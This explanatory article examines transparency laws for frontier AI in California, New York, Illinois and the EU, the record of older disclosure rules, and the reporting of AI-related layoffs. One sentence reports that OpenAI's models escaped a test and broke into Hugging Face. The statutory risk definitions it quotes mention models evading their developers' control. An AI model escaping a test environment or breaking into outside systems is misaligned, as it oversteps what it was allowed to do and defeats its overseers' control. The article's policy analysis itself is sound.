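# What transparency rules for frontier AI can verify, and whether they can govern its effects on work, daily life and risk

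## What transparency rules require and what it means to verify them

Transparency rules for frontier AI are laws that require the companies developing the most capable AI models to publish information about them or report it to an authority. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed such laws since 2024. The three American laws require a developer to write down how it handles severe risks, follow that document, and make no false statements about it. They don't set a level of safety that a model must reach before release. How much such a law achieves depends heavily on whether anyone outside the company can tell if the document is true.

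### Models, developers, duties and rights

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, able to write, program and answer questions across many fields. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators instead use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach it. The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also counts later training that the developer applies to an existing model, so a company can cross the threshold by improving an old model as well as by building a new one.

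The developer is the company that trains the model, not the hospital, employer or private person who uses it. SB 53 places most of its duties on "large frontier developers", those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. A start-up with less revenue that trained a model above the compute threshold would still have to publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents, but it would not have to publish a safety framework, which is a plan for assessing and limiting severe risks.

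A disclosure duty is a legal duty to publish information or report it to an authority, and the developer chooses the wording. An access right lets people outside the developer examine or request information themselves. Some access rights let regulators or researchers examine models and records. Others are for individuals, such as a job applicant who may ask for the data and reasons behind a rejection by hiring software. The rules for frontier models give individuals no such right. Where people have one, it comes from other provisions, including privacy law.

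Who receives a disclosure affects how much it can contain and who can check it. Anyone can read and contradict what a developer publishes, including former employees and rival laboratories. Attackers can read it too, so the laws allow summaries and redactions. A regulator can receive more sensitive material in confidence, but the value of this depends on whether its staff have the time and skill to question it. An auditor, meaning an independent third party who verifies claims with non-public information, may see the unredacted originals and report only conclusions. One risk assessment can therefore exist in a public version, one for the regulator and a full version, so a statement about "what the company disclosed" is unclear unless it specifies the version.

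The state laws are also narrow in scope. They concern "catastrophic risk", which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading the control of its developer or user. This definition excludes layoffs, biased hiring tools and a chatbot's effect on a lonely teenager. Separate disclosure rules for those exist or are under discussion, and they often bind different companies.

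### From SB 1047 to the present laws

The European Union legislated first with its AI Act, which has been in force since August 2024. The original proposal covered particular uses of AI, and negotiators later added a chapter on general-purpose models.

California's first attempt, SB 1047, went well beyond disclosure. It would have required developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down promptly, test them for safety, and undergo a third-party audit every year (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). The bill passed both chambers in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting among other things that it singled out models by size and cost without considering where people would use them. He then turned to a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its report in June 2025.

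That report is the origin of the phrase "trust but verify" in this field. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains the idea. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the law trusts them to design their own risk management and to disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies gain the power to verify what the companies claim. The purpose is partly to gather evidence for later laws, since legislators who act too early may entrench bad rules and those who wait may act too late. (Several contributors have since moved to bodies with a stake in the matter: California's Office of Emergency Services, Anthropic and OpenAI.)

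Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) fairly describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of the same law, since SB 53 replaces its shutdown requirement and compulsory audit with publication requirements. Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) reports that legislators also weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry. They kept the size threshold, which Newsom had criticised in SB 1047.

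SB 53 provides limited means of verification. The Office of Emergency Services receives confidential summaries and reviews incident reports, employees with safety duties have protection if they report dangers, and the Attorney General can sue. But the act gives neither office the power to test a model or demand the records behind a published claim. The Attorney General keeps any general investigative powers provided by other California law.

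New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, followed a similar path. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited the release of a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the removal of that clause, signed the bill in December 2025, and in March 2026 signed an amendment that rewrote the act based on California's text. Illinois became the third state in July 2026 with SB 315, which also copies most of California's wording but restores the annual audit that California had dropped from SB 1047. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the auditor must assess the company's internal controls as well as its compliance.

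California has begun to reconsider. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI asked the state to toughen a law the company had opposed, after its own models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The 2026 session closed with the governor's signing deadline on September 30 (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026). According to Moses, California now also has SB 813, which creates a voluntary class of state-credentialed auditors, and AB 1405, which sets up a register of AI auditors from 2029. Neither requires developers to be audited. An executive order of September 18 directed state agencies to develop recommendations on compulsory verification, embedded auditors and shutdown powers. The state published recommendations on November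 18, which include safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, 2026). They are proposals for legislation and are not yet binding.

### The four laws side by side

The relevant text for New York is the amended version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, because older summaries describe a version that will never take effect. For Illinois it is the public act, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and for California it is the text enacted in 2025. "Model report" here means the document that accompanies a model's release and describes its uses, tests and limits. Companies often call it a system card.

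| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | European Union (AI Act, general-purpose models) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Same thresholds; models that someone develops, deploys or operates in New York; academic research at accredited universities exempt | Same thresholds | All providers of general-purpose models; extra duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations; no revenue threshold |
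| What developers publish | Model report; large developers add summaries of risk assessments and publish a safety framework | Same, but the framework must describe measures "in detail" | Same, with risk summaries in machine-readable form; later also an audit summary and a redacted audit report | Summary of the content used for training |
| What they report to an authority, largely in confidence | Critical safety incidents within 15 days; from large developers, summaries of risk from internal use, by default every three months | Incidents within 72 hours; the same summaries; a statement of ownership and contacts every two years | Incidents within 72 hours; the same summaries; a statement of ownership and contacts every year | Notice that a model has crossed the systemic-risk line; technical documentation on request; serious incidents with systemic-risk models |
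| What others may inspect | The act gives no power of inspection | No power of inspection; the supervising office may add reporting duties | The state has no power to inspect models; the auditor sees all materials reasonably necessary, unredacted | The European Commission may demand documents and evaluate a model itself, with access that can extend to source code |
| Since when | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 | August 2, 2025; Commission's enforcement powers from August 2, 2026; models already on the market by August 2, 2027 |

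The American states and the EU require developers to disclose similar information, but to different readers. In California, developers publish their safety frameworks online. In the EU, developers that have signed the voluntary code of practice send their frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for such models. They publish summaries only where that helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. Outsiders therefore learn less than they do under the American rules, but the EU regulator can do more than its American counterparts because it can examine a model when it doubts a developer's claim.

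In Illinois, the auditor sees the unredacted material, but the developer sends the state a redacted audit report, and the state's right to request the report is also subject to redactions. A private firm paid by the developer will therefore know more than the agency that administers the act. The act's dates also do not quite match. The duty to publish model reports has no start date of its own, so it presumably begins when the act takes effect in January 2027. A large developer's report must summarise risk assessments carried out under its safety framework, but Illinois does not require a framework until a year later. In practice California's law fills the gap, because it already requires the same companies to have one.

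Secondary accounts of these laws can contain errors. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) correctly says that only Illinois requires audits and that New York has no whistleblower provisions. It also presents Illinois's anonymous reporting channel, with monthly updates to the employee and quarterly summaries to directors, as going beyond California's law, but California's SB 53 includes all of these features. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) says that every frontier developer must run an internal reporting channel, but SB 53 requires this only of large frontier developers.

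### Four checks on a disclosure

Suppose a city requires every restaurant to post its latest hygiene grade by the door. Any passerby can see whether the notice is there, but somebody has to compare it with the inspector's records to know whether it is accurate. An accurate notice can still be incomplete. For example, a restaurant with two kitchens might post only the grade of the cleaner one. Even an accurate and complete notice may not tell customers whether the food is safe for them, because a grade from last spring is weak evidence about tonight's oysters and doesn't cover nut allergies.

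The same four checks apply to any AI disclosure: whether it was made, whether it is accurate, whether it is complete, and whether it is sufficient for its purpose. We devised these checks for this reference. No statute sets them out as a test, and a developer can fail one without breaking any law.

Under the state laws, the frontier developer inspects itself, chooses the grading scale and reports the result, whereas a city inspector visits a restaurant and grades it.

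When a disclosure has to be on a website, it is easy to check whether the best-known companies have made it. For other companies, it can be hard to tell whether the law applies, because coverage depends on a model's training compute, which the developer knows and outsiders can only estimate. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, taking into account whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered. Outsiders also can't check whether a company has made a confidential filing, since only the receiving office knows whether it arrived.

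All three state laws forbid "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. If a company tests its model competently and sincerely reports that the model cannot give expert-level help with a biological weapon, the company has not broken this rule even if the report is wrong. An outside tester who disproves the claim has shown something important about the model, but has not yet shown that the company broke the rule.

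A model report is legally complete if it covers the items on the statutory list. For smaller developers, the list includes items such as release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also include their risk assessments, but a summary is enough. They may redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. SB 53 does not specify who may ask to see the unredacted text during that time, while in Illinois the auditor may ask to see it.

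Whether disclosure is enough depends on the rule's purpose, and legislators usually have more than one. In SB 53's findings, California's legislature wrote that it wanted to give the government and the public timely and accurate information, and also that collective safety would depend in part on developers taking due care. A report that a model has crossed a danger threshold informs people but protects them only if someone acts on it, and SB 53 requires the company to act only as far as its own framework commits it to. The developer also defines the thresholds. It could set them high, test its model properly, and report fully and truthfully that the model falls below all of them, but readers would still not know whether the model is dangerous.

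## Deciding whether disclosure is the right kind of rule

A building code requires builders to use beams of a certain strength. A disclosure rule would only require them to publish how strong the beams are, and the safety of the house would depend on buyers, insurers or newspapers objecting to weak ones. Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, describe the difference in terms of the signals a company receives. A company knows exactly what the government wants when it faces a standard or a tax, but under a disclosure rule it has to work this out from other people's reactions. Those reactions may be faint or contradictory, and the company may decide to do nothing. A legislator who chooses disclosure therefore needs some reason to expect a reaction.

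### From publication to changed conduct

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007), a book about eighteen disclosure policies, describes how disclosure works as an "action cycle". A company releases information because the law requires it. Someone outside the company notices and understands the information. That person then acts differently, perhaps by buying another product, turning down a job or pressing for a new law. The company sees the change and adjusts its conduct in the direction legislators wanted. Disclosure works only if all four steps happen, and each step has failed in practice.

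In hospitals, disclosure can fail at the first step. As Fung and colleagues noted in 2004, few people are present when a medical error happens, and patients, nurses and even doctors may not notice it, so it is very hard to know which reports are missing.

The second and third steps failed for many workers who handle dangerous chemicals. Since 1983, American employers have had to give these workers data sheets on the hazards. Fung and colleagues cite research in which workers understood about 60 percent of the contents, and in which only 51 percent of the sheets were at least partially accurate in every section. Even a worker who understands the sheet may have no other job to go to. People generally act on information when it helps them get something they already want, fits how they already make decisions, and is easy to follow.

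At the last step, the discloser may respond in a way that works against the policy's aim. After Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart surgery, more than half of the cardiac surgeons in one survey said they were less willing to operate on severely ill patients. This is why Fung and colleagues distinguish between a policy that changes behaviour and one that achieves its aim. For example, a shopper who reads the label and switches to low-fat cookies may then eat twice as many and be no healthier.

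### The record of older rules

On the research available in 2007, Fung and colleagues rated eight American policies as follows.

| Information disclosed | Who mostly used it | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company finances | Investors, analysts and brokers | Highly effective |
| Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles County | Diners | Highly effective |
| Mortgage lending by race, gender and income | Advocacy groups and bank regulators | Highly effective |
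| Nutrients in packaged food | Well-educated, health-conscious shoppers | Moderately effective |
| Toxic releases from factories | Legislators and regulators | Moderately effective |
| Hazardous chemicals at work | Employers and chemical suppliers | Moderately effective |
| Results of heart surgery in New York and Pennsylvania | Few patients or referring doctors | Ineffective |
| Plant closings and mass layoffs | Few workers | Ineffective |

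In several of these cases, disclosure worked mainly through people other than the members of the public whom legislators tend to picture reading a notice and choosing accordingly. Banks have had to report their mortgage lending since 1975. Advocacy groups used the figures to build public cases against particular banks, and federal regulators consulted the figures before approving mergers, so a bank planning a merger had a reason to lend more fairly first.

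A 1986 US law requires factories to report their toxic releases. Home buyers mostly ignored the figures, but executives at some large companies promised cuts of up to 90 percent as soon as reporting began. Congress and regulators also used the data to tighten the rules. Some of the reported improvement came only from changes in how companies reported, and some companies switched to chemicals that were not necessarily safer.

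New York's heart surgery reports don't fit the action cycle well. Risk-adjusted death rates fell substantially in the first three years, although patients and insurers did not seem to use the reports and better hospitals did not gain market share. The hospitals presumably cared about bad results for other reasons, such as professional pride. The book gives the two states' systems a combined rating of "ineffective", but says New York's may have been moderately effective.

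The evidence for Los Angeles restaurant grades, for years the standard example of successful disclosure, now looks much less certain. In 2003 the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie credited the letter grades in restaurant windows with a 20 percent fall in hospital admissions for foodborne illness. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, collected more data and found that the result did not hold up. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit Southern California in the years before grading began. Illness then fell sharply across the region in 1998, including in counties that had not changed their grading.

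Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply, but conceded that the decline in Los Angeles is statistically insignificant when compared with the rest of Southern California. That comparison matters most because those counties went through the same outbreak. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that better study designs lack the statistical power to detect even a substantial effect, so nobody knows whether the grades kept people out of hospital.

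The evidence for the earlier steps is better. Diners did seem to react to the grades in the original research, where revenue rose by 5.7 percent at restaurants with an A and fell by 1 percent at those with a C. But the grades also have to be reliable, and Daniel Ho, the Stanford law professor who led the 2019 reanalysis, had already found problems with them. According to the Transparency Policy Project, he found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York. In *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho recommends "transparency about transparency", meaning that a city should release its detailed inspection records so that outsiders can check the grading system as well as the restaurants.

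*Digitizing Disclosure* reports a later experiment in which researchers worked with San Francisco and the review site Yelp to show hygiene scores where people were already choosing a restaurant. Purchase intentions fell by 12 percent for restaurants with low scores, relative to those with higher ones. A prominent alert about poor hygiene reduced them by a further 9 percent, and restaurants that received an alert were less likely to get a second one. This is good evidence that disclosure can change conduct when the message is simple and the reader can easily eat somewhere else, but it is not direct evidence about illness.

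Nutrition labels, which advocates of AI transparency often invoke, are a less encouraging precedent. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recounts their history, drawing on work by the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling. In random samples from 1994, the Food and Drug Administration found that 48 percent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture nevertheless stopped using random sampling to verify labels, and between 1998 and 2008 the FDA secured only two court injunctions for misleading labels. Anyone could see that a product had a label, but after the sampling stopped hardly anyone was checking whether it was accurate. Food is also an easy case, because a laboratory can buy a can of soup and measure the vitamins without the manufacturer's help.

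Sesame labelling went wrong in another way. After American law made sesame an allergen that companies must declare, more companies listed it as an ingredient, since they were less likely to be penalised for declaring too much than too little. According to the Associated Press headline that Shen and colleagues cite, more foods actually contained sesame. People with the allergy saw more warnings and had fewer foods they could eat. An AI developer could similarly declare every conceivable risk for every model, which would protect the company but tell readers almost nothing.

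Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider make the most general attack on disclosure in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*. They argue, in Shen and colleagues' summary, that most people find the large volume of compulsory information neither understandable nor useful. For example, 50 different forms overwhelm people taking out home loans, and predatory lending continues. The objection is strong against rules that depend on busy people reading long documents, but weaker against the mortgage lending reports, whose main readers were advocacy groups and regulators with the time and motive to study them.

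### Three gaps in disclosure rules for AI

Shen and colleagues apply these lessons to laws on AI training data and find three places where the laws fall short.

The specification gap lies between what legislators want to achieve and what they ask companies to disclose. California's AB 2013, a 2024 law on training data, requires developers to post whether their data include personal information. A woman who wants to know whether a developer trained a model on her name and photographs learns nothing from a "yes". She would need some way to query the data about herself, and no current law provides one. (Shen and colleagues set out levels of data disclosure, from written descriptions up to the complete data set.)

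The enforcement gap is the difference between what a disclosure law requires and what officials can make companies truthfully disclose. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it, so California's Attorney General would probably have to rely on the state's general unfair competition law, which carries penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A developer that honestly discloses its use of copyrighted books may invite a much more expensive lawsuit, so keeping quiet can be the rational choice. Even an active enforcer would struggle to check disclosures, because officials usually can't tell from a model's answers which data it was trained on. Shen and colleagues also warn that policing disclosures can draw staff away from worse offences.

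The impact gap remains even when the information is adequate and the law is well enforced. Readers may not understand the information. They may have no better product to switch to, since most developers train their models on as much of the internet as they can get. A company can also comply by listing thousands of unranked data sources, or by using phrases such as "publicly available online content", without changing its practices.

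Shen and colleagues write only about training data, but their questions are also useful for safety rules. There is a specification gap, because legislators want to know whether a model is dangerous, while a published safety framework describes how the company intends to find out. The enforcement gap is narrower on paper than it is for training data, since SB 53 lets the Attorney General sue over false statements about catastrophic risk. The impact gap is wider in one respect, because most of the people at risk are not customers. A diner who avoids a dirty restaurant protects herself, but a hospital gains little by choosing the AI model that a stranger is less likely to use to make a pathogen.

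So customers are unlikely to drive the action cycle for catastrophic risk. That leaves legislators and regulators, and perhaps investors, insurers, rival developers and the company's own staff. The closest precedent is the toxic release reports, which worked largely because they gave figures to officials who already wanted stricter rules.

### The case for starting with disclosure

The argument for disclosure in frontier AI is mostly that nobody yet knows what a good safety standard would contain. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) starts from this premise. Testing methods go out of date within months, while agreed standards may take years, so a rigid rule would probably lock in the wrong tests. Anthropic proposed that the largest developers publish a safety framework, certify that they follow it, and publish a model report. It mentioned annual revenue of around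 $100 million or annual research or capital spending of around $1 billion as possible thresholds. Lying about compliance would be illegal. Leading companies already published such documents voluntarily, and a law would stop them from withdrawing them later.

This last point is a good one, because companies are most likely to drop a voluntary practice when it becomes expensive. But the company also writes the promises that the law holds it to. A firm that commits to strict limits takes on more legal risk than one that commits to vague limits, so over time the law may reward vagueness. Anthropic wants the requirements to stay light and flexible, and to adapt as a consensus on good practice emerges. It would then be up to legislators to deal with vague promises, and they have no obligation to return to the subject.

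*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that a company knows more about its product's dangers than anyone else and has a financial reason to keep quiet. Its main example is tobacco, where internal documents show that cigarette companies had confirmed the harm in their own research while publicly emphasising doubt. On this view, transparency has to include third-party evaluation and whistleblower protection, because a company will not volunteer what it wants to hide. The report does not endorse particular legislation, and it expressly leaves out labour and the future of work, so it offers little support for using the same kind of rule in those areas.

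The tobacco example also supports the other side. America's first cigarette regulation, in 1966, was a disclosure rule. It put one mild sentence on each packet, after companies had lobbied against anything stronger. Weaker federal regulation then overrode tougher state efforts. A weak disclosure rule can be worse than none if it replaces a better one.

AI policy currently faces that risk. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* treats the laws of California, New York and Illinois as a consensus that Congress should adopt. If Congress adopted only what the three laws have in common, it would leave out the independent audit that Illinois requires. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the consensus as imperfect, with disagreement over key definitions and scope.

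Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, agree that reducing uncertainty is arguably the main task for now. But they want the law to cover large AI developers based on company characteristics, such as annual spending on AI research, rather than the compute used to train a particular model. Their best evidence is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small 2024 model that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the usual compute threshold. Some risks also don't come from any particular model. For example, a company may guard its algorithmic secrets badly, or an employee may sabotage its safety systems.

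A spending threshold can also miss a smaller company that builds something dangerous cheaply, perhaps by using methods that a richer one discovered. Regulators would still have to decide what counts as AI research. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not claim that their approach should be the only one, and they do not say how strict the rules should be. A law that covers companies could require publication or a great deal more.

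Some people who expect very powerful AI soon also want to begin with disclosure. *Radical Optionality*, an online essay, recommends reporting duties as a way for governments to develop expertise before they need it, without creating large barriers to innovation. John Bailey, in an October 2026 report for the American Enterprise Institute, likewise calls disclosure the right starting point. The weakness of starting there is that officials learn from reports only if an agency has people who can read and question them, and the danger may arrive while they are still learning.

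The America First Policy Institute makes a conservative case for compulsory disclosure that has little to do with catastrophes. It wants Americans to know what political values developers build into their models, and parents to know how chatbots treat children. Disclosure is more likely to work directly in the second case, because a parent who learns something alarming can act on it immediately.

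### The case for requiring more

Critics of disclosure usually doubt that information alone will change what companies do. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would keep the published safety framework but require it to meet federal standards. The government would examine developers, and accredited private firms would audit them. Developers would also file confidential quarterly reports on how far AI is automating their own research, so that the standards can be kept up to date.

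The strongest argument for required standards is that a company has to meet them whether or not anyone reads what it discloses. Archon Fung himself told CommonWealth Beacon that mortgage lending needed more traditional regulation as well as disclosure, because part of the problem arose in transactions well upstream of the borrower. Decisions about how to train and secure a model are upstream in the same way. The California report's short examples of successful governance are pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belts, none of which works mainly by informing the public.

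Anthropic's objection that a standard is only as good as the test behind it still applies. ARI partly answers this by proposing repeated rounds of standard-setting, in which accredited verifiers contribute what they have learned. That would help with outdated tests, but the government would need far more expertise than it has. A company could also pass every test and still pose a danger nobody had thought to test for.

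Requiring approval before training or release would go further than disclosure and put the burden of proof on the developer, as drug regulation does. The argument for it is strongest where harm is irreversible. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it can't recall the copies, and the action cycle begins only once there is a disclosure to read. But before training, the model does not exist, so a regulator could judge only the company's plan. Approval before release may come too late. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that dangerous properties are likely to emerge during training, and the company may already be using the model internally by the time a regulator reviews it. An agency without a reliable test would tend either to approve everything or to hold up harmless products for months.

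Supporters of liability would avoid some of this by making developers pay for harm. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, included a version of this approach. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, the bill would have required developers to take reasonable care against critical harms and let the Attorney General seek damages when a failure to do so caused one. Liability appeals to them because no official has to know the right precautions in advance. The developer, who knows most, has to find them and pay for the harm if it gets them wrong.

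A lawsuit comes after the damage. A company may not have enough money to pay for a catastrophe, which weakens its incentive to prevent one, and a victim may be unable to prove what the model contributed to the harm. Bommasani and colleagues describe litigation as reactive and piecemeal. They give the example of the Morris worm, a program that infected 5 to 10 percent of computers on the internet within a day in 1988. A court convicted its author, but the vulnerabilities remained. Liability can also discourage disclosure, because published documents can help a plaintiff show that a company knew of a danger, which gives the company a reason to write less down.

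These tools can be used together. An inspector enforcing a standard needs information, and so does a court. The practical question is whether publishing or reporting that information is enough on its own.

### Choosing a rule

A legislator can work through the choice in four steps.

1. **Name the harm.** "AI safety" is too broad to design anything around. "A model gives a stranger expert help with a pathogen" and "a chatbot encourages a teenager to harm himself" are specific enough, and they lead to different rules.

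2. **Name who would act.** For the chatbot it might be a parent or a school. For the pathogen it is unlikely to be a customer, so the rule needs a regulator, a legislature or someone else with a reason to read the disclosure and the skill to understand it. If nobody fits, publication will probably change very little.

3. **Establish what they could do, and how soon.** A parent can delete the app. California's Attorney General can sue a developer for a false statement, but SB 53 gives him no power to stop the release of a model that its developer has honestly described as dangerous. Where the reader can't act in time, the law needs a safety standard, an approval requirement or a power to intervene, with disclosure as a source of evidence.

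4. **Work out what they would need to know.** The parent needs to know how the chatbot behaves in long conversations with minors, and gains nothing from the size of the training data. The regulator needs the results of dangerous-capability tests and enough detail about the conditions to judge them. If only the developer could tell whether such information is true, the law should give someone else a right to inspect it.

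## Disclosure about jobs, layoffs and hiring software

The laws on frontier models do not cover jobs. AI developers would struggle to report job losses because they seldom know why a customer has dismissed someone. Employers know more, and can report how many jobs they have cut because of AI and whether they use software to screen applicants. Developers can report how often people use their models for each occupation's tasks, but publishing this data is voluntary. New York State has asked employers about layoffs, and New York City has required them to publish tests of their hiring software, but neither effort has produced much reliable information so far.

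### What employers report about layoffs

American employers must give advance notice of large layoffs under WARN laws, named after the federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act. Fung and colleagues rated these notices ineffective.

In March 2025 New York's Department of Labor added a compulsory question about technology to its layoff notice form. Employers must tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs and then name the technology, according to National Law Review. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Related Layoffs Test New York's Ability to Track Job Losses* (2026) reports that more than 160 companies, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, filed notices over the following year, and none attributed its cuts to technology. A department spokesperson confirmed the count. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*,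 reported in December that still no notice had cited AI, but she describes the period as the year since the change, so she may be relying on the March count.

A count of zero is hard to interpret. These companies may not have replaced anyone with AI, or some may have done so and did not report it. They may also have read the question narrowly. Published summaries of the question differ. Gutstein and Uddin (2025), in *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*, write of job losses "related to" technology, while TheWrap's *New York Becomes First State to Require Employers Disclose* uses "due to". A company that laid off workers after buying an AI system and then losing a big customer might answer yes to the first wording and no to the second.

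Employers don't have to file the form for smaller layoffs. New York's threshold for a mass layoff is 25 full-time employees if they make up at least a third of the site's workforce, and 250 otherwise. Thubron's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* describes a dispute at Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx, which laid off 12 nurses who argued to insurers that patients' care was necessary. Their union blames AI software. The hospital calls the union's claims inaccurate and misleading, and says the software is a nonclinical program that helps with paperwork. Because 12 layoffs are too few to require a notice, no official had to examine which side was right.

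Connecticut now has a similar question, according to Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026). California has gone further with SB 951, described in National Law Review's *California Amends Cal/WARN Act to Require AI and Automation Disclosures*. Employers there will have to report the number of layoffs attributable to automation, the occupations and places affected, the job functions they are automating and the type of technology they are using. The state will publish a summary every quarter.

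New York's legislature has passed a broader bill, the AI Labor Information Act, which would require companies to report every year, even if they had laid no one off. It would cover businesses with more than 50 employees and all publicly traded companies, according to Thompson Coburn's *New York Legislature passes AI workforce impact disclosure bill*. In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner have proposed quarterly reports from publicly traded companies and federal agencies, which the Labor Department would publish.

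| Rule or proposal | What counts as AI-related | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York mass-layoff notice | "Technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs | In use since March 2025 |
| Connecticut mass-layoff notice | The employer's use of AI or other technology was "a contributing factor" | In force since October 1, 2026 |
| California SB 951 | Layoffs "caused in whole or in substantial part by" AI or other automated technology | In force from January 1, 2027 (Giella gives July 2027) |
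| New York AI Labor Information Act | Jobs lost or gained, hours changed and posts not refilled, "due in full or in part" to AI | Passed in June 2026; no report of the governor signing or vetoing it |
| Hawley-Warner AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Layoffs, hires, unfilled posts and retraining "substantially due to" AI | Pending in both houses; lapses if Congress does not pass it by January 3, 2027 |

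The U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) does not define "substantially due to". It also contains no procedure for checking answers and no penalty for wrong ones. The New York bill has a penalty of up to $500 a day, but it is for failing to report.

### One layoff with several honest answers

Suppose an insurance company with 5,000 employees gives its claims staff an AI system in January, merges two regional offices in June and cuts 500 jobs in September. Its managers know the following about the cuts.

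| Posts cut | Background |
| --- | --- |
| 120 | Claims handlers whose routine work the AI system now does |
| 180 | Staff whose posts duplicated others after the merger, which was practical only because the system let one office handle both regions' claims |
| 110 | Savings across the company, partly to pay for the AI system |
| 90 | Business lost to a cheaper rival that also uses AI |

The Hawley-Warner bill covers people whose own functions AI has taken over, so the company could honestly report 120, or 300 if it regards the merger as part of the automation. The New York bill also includes jobs lost partly because of the employer's use of AI, which could bring the figure to 410. A count of workers affected by AI in general might reach 500. On New York's existing form, the company would tick one box, and readers could not tell whether the tick covered 120 people or all of them.

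The 180 jobs lost in the merger show why a better definition would not fully solve this. Those people would still have jobs if the company had bought the system but kept both offices, or if it had never bought the system, since it could not then have merged the offices. An analyst who attributes to each cause every job that would have survived without it will therefore count 360 losses among 180 people. A law can set out how to divide the losses between the two causes, but that division is an accounting convention, and no inspection of the company could show that it was correct.

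An inspector with full access to the company's records could still find out when the company bought the system, which tasks it performs and what reasons managers gave the board. If a board paper proposed replacing 120 claims handlers with software and the company left the box blank, that would be strong evidence of a false answer. But the records could not show how many people the company would have dismissed that year without AI.

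Real announcements are just as mixed. Market Realist's *Over 100 companies including Nike and Amazon submit layoff plans* (2026) reports that Angi, a marketplace for home services, planned to cut about 350 jobs to lower its costs, reshape its workforce and benefit from AI efficiencies. The web-software company Tailwind laid off most of its engineers, and its chief executive blamed AI for damaging its revenue. Those layoffs would probably not count under the Hawley-Warner wording, because AI had hurt the business rather than taken over the engineers' work.

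### Reasons to report too little or too much

Briefly's *No Company Has Admitted to Replacing Workers With AI in New York* points out that a company that admits to replacing people with software risks its reputation. It may also provoke its union. The nurses at Montefiore had recently won a contract with safeguards against AI, and one of their representatives said the layoffs breached it. The original plan for New York's question would also have given employers a financial reason to leave the box blank. According to SHRM's *NY Proposes AI Layoff Disclosure Rule Under WARN Act*, a company that gave AI as the reason for a mass layoff would have had to give the workers access to training.

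Companies can have a reason to cite AI when they explain layoffs to investors, who may prefer to hear that a company is becoming more efficient than that it hired too many people or is losing customers. Giella reports that Challenger, Gray and Christmas, a firm that tracks announced layoffs, counted 142,393 American job cuts attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21 percent of all the cuts it recorded. That count covers different companies and a different period from New York's count of zero, so the contrast does not prove that anyone lied, but it makes the zero hard to accept as a measure of AI's effect on jobs.

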